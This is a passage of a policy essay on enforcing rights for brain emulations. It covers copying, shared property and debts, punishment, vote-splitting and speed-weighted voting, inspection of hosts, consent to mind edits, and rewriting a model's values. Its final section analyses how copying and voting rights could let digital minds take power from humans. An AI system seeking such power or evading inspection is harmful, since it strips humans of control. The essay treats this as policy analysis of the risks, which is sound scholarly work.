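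The clearest exception is a world in which governments have agreed to stop developing AI. The memo puts the chance of both such a halt and emulations being useful for safety at only about 1%. Under a halt, an emulation might be the most capable mind anyone was allowed to run, so a country could gain a lot by having the first one. The halt would also need inspectors, and a well-secured data centre would make it easier to hide violations from them.

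## Can rights be enforced for minds that can be copied and edited?

A data centre secure enough to hide banned AI research could also hide a captive emulation from the police. Before anyone can enforce an emulation's rights, the law has to specify who holds each right, which is hard when ten people all remember being Ines. And once the police find a violation, a court needs some way to remedy it.

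Computer security can't determine who holds a right. It can protect a record of which copy started when, but that record doesn't settle which copy should own Ines's savings. Security can both help and hinder the detection of violations, since it protects an inspector's logs from the host and the host's machines from the inspector. It helps more with remedies. A court that controls the keys to a machine can stop a program or send Ines's saved state to a better host, but only if the court knows the machine exists.

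### Rights that survive copying

Copying causes little trouble for some rights. If Ines has a right not to be tortured and makes nine copies of herself, all ten can hold that right in full. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a case for giving digital people rights that mainly require others to leave them alone, such as rights to own property and make contracts, and perhaps to sue humans who harm them. They discuss digital people in general rather than emulations specifically.

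Ten copies of an emulation can all have the right to own property, but copying the emulation does not copy the money in its bank account. Votes and welfare payments raise the same problem, because each new claimant reduces everyone else's share.

Enforcing rights also requires deciding how many people a set of identical copies counts as. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) imagines running one person's life many times on sealed computers with identical inputs, and asks whether a thousand such runs are worth about a thousand lives or only one. The answer affects what people would build, since scanning one brain and copying it a thousand times would probably be much cheaper than scanning a thousand brains. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal.

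The law could mostly avoid the question of whether identical copies count as one victim or several. Copies that have any contact with the outside world soon stop being identical. And if a court counted ten identical tortured copies as one victim, the torturer would face no extra penalty for torturing the other nine.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are too conservative and human-centred, and likens them to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it no longer fits. This objection seems fairer when applied to AIs with strange needs than to emulations, who would start out wanting most of what the Declaration protects. But it does apply to any right that assumes each person has one body and one life.

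### Ten people with one bank account

Suppose Ines has 1,000 units of savings and owes a bank 500. She makes nine copies of herself, and all ten remember earning the money. A few weeks later, one of the ten commits a crime that carries a ten-year sentence. The law could divide everything equally, leave everything with the original, or treat the ten as a single owner and debtor.

| | Divide equally | Original alone | Clan jointly |
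|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 1,000 | 100 each | 1,000 for one, nothing for nine | One fund that all ten own |
| Earlier debt of 500 | 50 each | 500 for one | 500 from the fund |
| One copy's ten-year sentence | One year each | Ten years for the original, guilty or not | A fine on the fund |

Equal division discourages Ines from copying herself, because she would give up 900 units, but it doesn't discourage an emulation with no savings. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations, worried that someone who made 100 copies might leave each with too little to live on.

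If one of the ten later makes nine more copies of herself, and the law divides the whole 1,000 among all nineteen, each gets about 53 units. She and her new copies would together hold about 526, up from the 100 she had alone, so everyone in the clan would have a reason to copy faster than the others. It would be much safer to let each copy divide only her own 100. The law would also have to exclude copies made without Ines's consent. Otherwise a thief could run nine stolen copies and, through them, claim 900 of her 1,000 units.

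If the original keeps everything, Ines has a strong incentive to make copies, because they start with nothing and will accept almost any terms she offers. But nine of the ten people who remember making that decision will be poor because of it, so if she cares about them she will sign a contract in their favour before the copying. It may also be hard to say which one is the original. Another participant in *Ideas wanted* pointed out that copies and originals are no different for emulations. Every time Ines moves to a new computer, the program that starts there is a copy. The law would have to rely on a record of who counts as the original, and anyone who could alter the record could take her money.

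If a clan of copies owns its property jointly, nobody becomes poor by waking up as a copy. But in a clan of ten, a member who spends 10 units bears only one unit of the cost, so the fund will soon be empty unless the clan controls spending. It also needs to control copying, since every new member has a claim on the fund. Some clans might manage this well. Hanson expects members to trust one another enough for clans to become units of finance and legal liability.

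Bostrom and Shulman, who discuss digital minds in general, also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation. They reason that the law already holds a person responsible for what she did years ago, and two recent copies may be more alike than a person and her younger self. They add that the law might have to stop one copy from selling valuable knowledge that all the copies have, because otherwise nobody would invest in training them. For example, if one copy of Ines sold her engineering skill to everyone, the other nine might lose their livelihood.

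### Debts and crimes

Dividing debts equally would make them easy to escape. If Ines owed 500 units, she could split the debt with nine short-lived copies in the morning and owe only 50 herself when the copies ended that evening. If only the original owed the money, Ines could give her savings to a copy and then let herself end. Courts already reverse gifts that people make to cheat their creditors, and they would have to do so here.

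Joint liability closes both loopholes because the bank can collect the full 500 from whichever members still exist, so lenders would probably charge clans less interest. But joint liability is harsh when one member borrows after the copying. One gambler could ruin nine careful people, so they would want a veto over her loans, and over time all ten might end up asking one another's permission for most things.

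Punishment is harder to share than debt. Splitting a ten-year sentence among ten copies would imprison nine innocent people for a year each. Punishing only the original would be worse, since she may have done nothing and the guilty copy would go free. Most courts would punish the copy who committed the crime, but this does not deter a clan that uses a copy who was going to end that night anyway.

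A fine on the clan's fund would deter the crime if the police catch enough criminals. Suppose the crime brings in 300 units, and a clan that is caught has to return them and pay a fine. If the police catch half of such crimes, any fine above 300 makes them unprofitable. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 2,700, but Ines's clan has only 1,000. Joint liability therefore can't make up for poor detection unless clans are rich enough to pay large fines.

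If Ines commits the crime first and then makes the copies, all ten remember doing it. Punishing only one would let a criminal reduce her chance of prison from certainty to one in ten. Punishing all ten would impose a hundred years of prison for a single offence. Neither seems right, but the second at least gives her no reason to copy herself to escape punishment. When nobody is sure whether the plan came before the copying, a court could question a saved state from that time, as Hanson suggests.

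Responsibility and ownership could be settled without deciding which copy is really Ines. A reasonable default might be for the clan to compensate victims and pay old debts, while only copies who took part in a crime or remember planning it could be imprisoned. Property could be divided according to whatever contract Ines signed before she was copied.

### Votes at the price of hardware

Elections are much harder to protect from copying, because a voter's copies will usually agree with her. At Hanson's illustrative price of $10 a year for an emulation at natural speed, a candidate could gain a million extra votes by running a million copies of herself for a year, which would cost $10 million. Running them only on election day would cost about $27,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that giving every AI instance a vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves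 fastest. Hanson likewise concludes that one vote per emulation "works badly".

Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds that reliably support a cause. They see a similar problem with welfare. If a government guarantees every emulation a minimum income, one that is content to live on it can make a million copies of itself, and the government would owe them $10 million a year. Limits on reproduction would therefore be needed almost at once, whereas a human population takes generations to grow that much.

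One proposal in *Ideas wanted* is to make new copies wait for the vote, as children do, so that they have time to form their own opinions. But if the wait were eighteen years of the copy's own time, an emulation running at a hundred times natural speed would complete it in 66 days. Since running costs are roughly proportional to speed, each vote would cost about $180 however fast the copy ran. That is far more than three cents, but a billionaire could still afford many of them. The law could instead require copies to have become different enough from their original, but another participant thought such a test would be too easy to cheat. If a government required copies to vote differently from their originals, it would be more or less choosing the result.

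A more promising suggestion is to divide a person's vote whenever she is copied. If Ines has one vote and makes nine copies, she and the copies each get a tenth of a vote. Buying hardware to run more copies then gives her no extra influence, and a copy who changes her mind can still vote against the others. As with property, the rule should ignore copies made without Ines's consent. Otherwise a thief could reduce her to a tenth of a vote by making nine copies of her.

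The rule would leave most of the population with almost no say. In Hanson's forecast, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages, so the emulations doing most of the world's work would have about 1,000 votes in total, against billions for biological humans. The rule would also need to cover new minds that are not just copies. Emma, the composite emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, combines scans of thousands of volunteers, and it is unclear whether she should have one vote, thousands, or none.

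### Would it help to weight votes by speed?

Under speed-weighted voting, an emulation running at ten times natural speed gets ten votes. A sensible argument for this is that she experiences a government's four-year term as forty years. Speed weighting also removes any advantage in splitting one fast voter into many slow ones. A thousand copies running at a thousandth of natural speed would have one vote between them, instead of the thousand they would have under one vote per emulation.

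Weighting votes by speed doesn't stop the rich from buying votes. If cost is proportional to speed, $10 million a year buys a million votes, whether the buyer spends it on a million ordinary copies or 10,000 copies at a hundred times natural speed. A participant in *Ideas wanted* made the same objection. Averaging each voter's speed over the previous year would at least prevent someone from gaining a million votes by running a million copies for election day alone, because those copies would count for only about 2,700 votes.

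Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting is feasible but would need intrusive monitoring. Officials would have to know how fast every emulation had been running, including those on private computers. A host that disliked Ines's politics could also shrink her vote by slowing her down. Humans would have relatively little voting power, because a million emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as a billion humans.

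*Ideas wanted* also contains a stranger proposal, in which citizens contribute memories to an artificial representative who then knows what their lives are like. Copies have nearly the same memories, so making more of them adds little to the representative's memory. But whoever merges the memories could secretly leave out inconvenient ones.

Dividing the vote at copying is probably the best of these rules for stopping people from buying elections. But it protects emulations poorly from mistreatment because it leaves them so few votes. Their basic rights would therefore need protection that a majority of voters could not easily remove.

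Unlicensed copies would still be a problem. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, even though they hold that a mind's origin should not affect how much it matters morally. The limit would remove much of the incentive to make such copies, but it would also create a class of people with fewer rights because of someone else's crime. One participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed punishing the copier by transferring her property and rights to the copies, but the copier might not mind much if she cared about her copies as much as herself.

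### Finding every copy

Freeing a kidnapped person ends the kidnapping, but if a thief has made 50 copies of Ines, freeing one leaves 49 captive. If he has spread them over ten hidden computers and the police have a 90% chance of finding each, they have only about a 35% chance of finding all ten. Even if they do, he may have kept an inactive saved state on a disk.

Court orders have the same weakness. An order to produce Ines is written as if there were only one of her, so a host could obey it by producing one copy and keeping the rest. The court would have to demand every copy and then find out whether the host was telling the truth about how many there are.

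Inspectors could compare the computing power a data centre uses with its register of emulations. If it uses enough to run 1,000 people at natural speed and the register lists 950, someone has to explain the difference. But 50 captives running at a hundredth of natural speed would use only half as much computing power as one ordinary emulation, which inspectors could easily miss. Captives that slow would be nearly useless as workers, so this check would protect emulations much better from slavery than from a kidnapper who wants hostages.

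Enforcing emulations' rights would eventually require someone to inspect the computers they run on, which conflicts with privacy. Police who search an emulation's computer can read her mind, while a search of her flat would show them her letters and furniture. To inspect encrypted machines, they would also need a way around the encryption, which a thief could steal and use.

Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind and, like Hanson's police copies, forgets its visit after reporting whether a crime was taking place. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They also expect inspection to lead to the enforcement of other laws inside the computer, such as minimum wages, workplace safety rules and bans on gambling or drugs. These laws might well be good for Ines. But an inspector that can recognise torture could also recognise a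 banned opinion, and forgetting wouldn't protect anything the law required it to report.

A less intrusive system could begin with the signed statements that confidential computing produces, which can show what program a machine is running without revealing Ines's thoughts. They can't show how she is, because the same program can run a contented Ines or a terrified one, so the inspector would have to ask her in private. To stop the host from replacing her with a happier saved state just before the interview, an outsider would have to keep a log of every pause and restart. The inspector would read her mind only if she agreed or a court ordered it. This system could catch many abusive hosts if their computers were registered and the chips were hard to fake.

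### Putting things right

Rescuing copies would create its own legal problems. Forty freed copies of Ines would all remember her savings, but a law that protected her from thieves would give them no share. The thief is the obvious person to pay them, and his computers would be especially useful because the copies need hardware to stay alive. A court could give the copies the machines they were found on. If the thief had rented or stolen the computing power, the copies might need public support.

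An emulation whose host wrongly deleted her could be restored from a backup, though she would lose whatever had happened since the last save. No court can now do as much for a murder victim. Bradley and Saad are more doubtful about backups as an answer to Emma's treatment. Running each backup may create another person who should not have been created, there is no obvious rule about when to save her, and the backups may not last. These are good reasons not to let a developer excuse deletions by pointing to its archive, but they are weaker objections to restoring Ines after a crime if she wanted to be restored.

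Copying also weakens the simplest remedy, which is to leave. If Ines resigns on Thursday, her host can start the copy saved on Monday, before she resigned. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that digital people might have a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded.

Taken literally, the ban would miss this case, because Monday's Ines never objected to anything. To be of much use, a refusal would have to cover earlier saved states of the copy who refused, but it shouldn't cover the other nine copies, who may like their jobs. One workable rule would bar anyone from restarting an earlier Ines in the same conditions until an outsider has told her that she later refused and she has agreed to go back. Someone outside the host's control would have to keep the record of her refusal, or the host could delete it along with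 Thursday's copy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for the digital minds that society permits. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say if it wanted to leave. They raise the possibility of banning the simulation of living people without their consent. That ban would be easier to enforce than most rules about emulations, because an emulation of someone who had never agreed to be scanned would itself be evidence of a crime.

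### What consent proves after an edit

Suppose a host edits an emulation named Ines so that she loves checking bridges for sixteen hours a day, then asks whether she minds the change. She says she is delighted. If the edit worked, she would say this whether or not it was good for her, so her answer is almost no evidence either way.

Bradley and Saad use Emma to give several reasons why this kind of consent fails. OpenMind, her developer, can't get her consent before it shapes her values, because she doesn't yet have values on which to base a decision. Her consent also wouldn't be informed, since the company tests her by deceiving her. It might not last either, because her mind keeps changing and she may later reject what she once accepted. Bradley and Saad also think consent needs stronger evidence when a procedure harms someone for other people's benefit. Doctors should be surer that a donor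 wants to give a kidney to a stranger than that a patient wants a routine treatment.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that even people who choose to edit their motives may misjudge the change and then be unwilling to reverse it, because their new motives make them want to keep it. They also worry that employers, religious authorities, friends and governments could pressure people to edit themselves, particularly to become extremely loyal to some faction. But they see benefits too, such as breaking an addiction or keeping a promise, which emulations would lose if all editing were banned.

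One proposal is to let an earlier saved state of an emulation observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Suppose someone saves a copy of an emulation named Ines before she is edited. A week later, an independent host starts the saved Ines, who talks to the edited one, looks at how she lives and approves or vetoes the edit. The saved Ines's opinion is worth more than the edited Ines's because the edit has not shaped it. If good and bad edits are equally common, and the saved Ines would approve 90% of good edits and 20% of bad ones, her approval raises the chance that an edit is good from 50% to about 82%.

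Her first verdict should be final, and the host should have no influence over what she sees. If the host could restart her and present the case differently each time, a bad edit with a 20% chance of approval at each attempt would have about an 89% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts.

A host could also make a hundred small edits, each approved by the Ines who existed just before it, and the result might still be someone the first Ines would have found appalling. Also consulting a much older saved state would catch this, but older states are poor judges of ordinary growth, just as many adults would not want their twenty-year-old selves to veto how they live now. The veto should therefore apply to direct edits of the mind, not to what Ines learns or comes to believe through experience.

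Deciding what should follow a veto is harder. The edited Ines probably likes who she is, so reversing the edit would mean changing her without her consent. Letting her continue and also restarting the earlier Ines would respect both, but they would have to share one set of savings. It would be better to test the edit on a short-lived copy who had agreed to this beforehand, and to change Ines only if the saved state approved. But once edited, even that copy might no longer agree to end.

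### May anyone change the values of a mind that matters?

Bradley and Saad argue that rewriting the goals and beliefs of a mind like Emma's would ordinarily be brainwashing. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the thought, even though she hasn't heard a better argument or discovered a mistake. Doing this to a human would plainly be wrong, so the company has to justify doing it to her.

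Some philosophers have suggested creating minds that want to serve from the beginning, so that nobody has to override their wishes. Bradley and Saad discuss the example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose deepest desire is to plunge into the Sun and send back data. They say Emma could not start out like this, because her developer can instil values only through long training. They also doubt that making Sun Probe would be right. If its mission were trivial, its willingness to die would show a lack of self-respect. Its makers may also have denied it any chance to reconsider its values, and if they did allow it to reconsider, it might change its mind.

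OpenMind could still argue that an emulation with dangerous goals would be worse than a brainwashed one. Bradley and Saad accept that we have strong reason to make powerful minds safe, and they don't claim this can't be done ethically. But they think the company created much of the danger it now cites. They also reject the excuse that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, because every company in the race could use it, and the race continues partly because companies do. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's would require a justification.

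Their argument is strongest against building someone like Emma, who becomes a coherent person only after millions of subjective years of adjustment. Ines starts with an adult's mind and values, so nobody has to train them into her. A host that edits her to make her more obedient has a much weaker excuse. Safety might still be a reason to test her before giving her control of anything dangerous, as people already do with pilots and soldiers, but an employer can turn her away if she fails without rewriting her.

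Among other policies, Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest legal protections and a tax based on how strongly a system shows signs of having morally important interests and how badly its user would be treating it if it did have them. Emulations would nearly always show strong signs of such interests, so the tax on them would mostly depend on their treatment. That could give careless companies a reason to treat emulations better. It would do little about a host that hides what it does, because the tax office would rely on the same inspectors as the police.

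### Could these rights make a takeover easier?

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not recommend giving digital people as many rights as possible. They warn that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power and so help them take control from humans, gradually or suddenly. Concern for digital minds' welfare could also rule out some methods of keeping them safe, a conflict that Emma's case illustrates.

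But they also argue that digital people who can own things, make contracts and pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive anyone or seize power. That seems particularly plausible for emulations, since they would have human motives. Ines would have strong reason to help a revolt if she were captive, but less if she were free and had savings she might lose in it.

The warning applies more to some rights than to others. A right not to be tortured gives Ines almost no power over anyone else. A right to leave gives her a little, and more if all the emulations who run a city's power stations can leave on the same day. Unlimited copying is dangerous when combined with one vote per copy and the right to buy as much hardware as one can afford, because a clan could then take over a country without breaking a law. Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedoms such as reproduction and speech would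 have to change for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, and compare this to campaign finance laws that limit billionaires' use of money in politics.

Limits on copying and voting would therefore reduce the risk of a takeover without removing the protections that mistreated emulations most need. But good treatment would do little to restrain the loyal groups that Shulman describes. Their members would have no grievances for the law to remedy, and would want the right to own computers mainly to run more copies.
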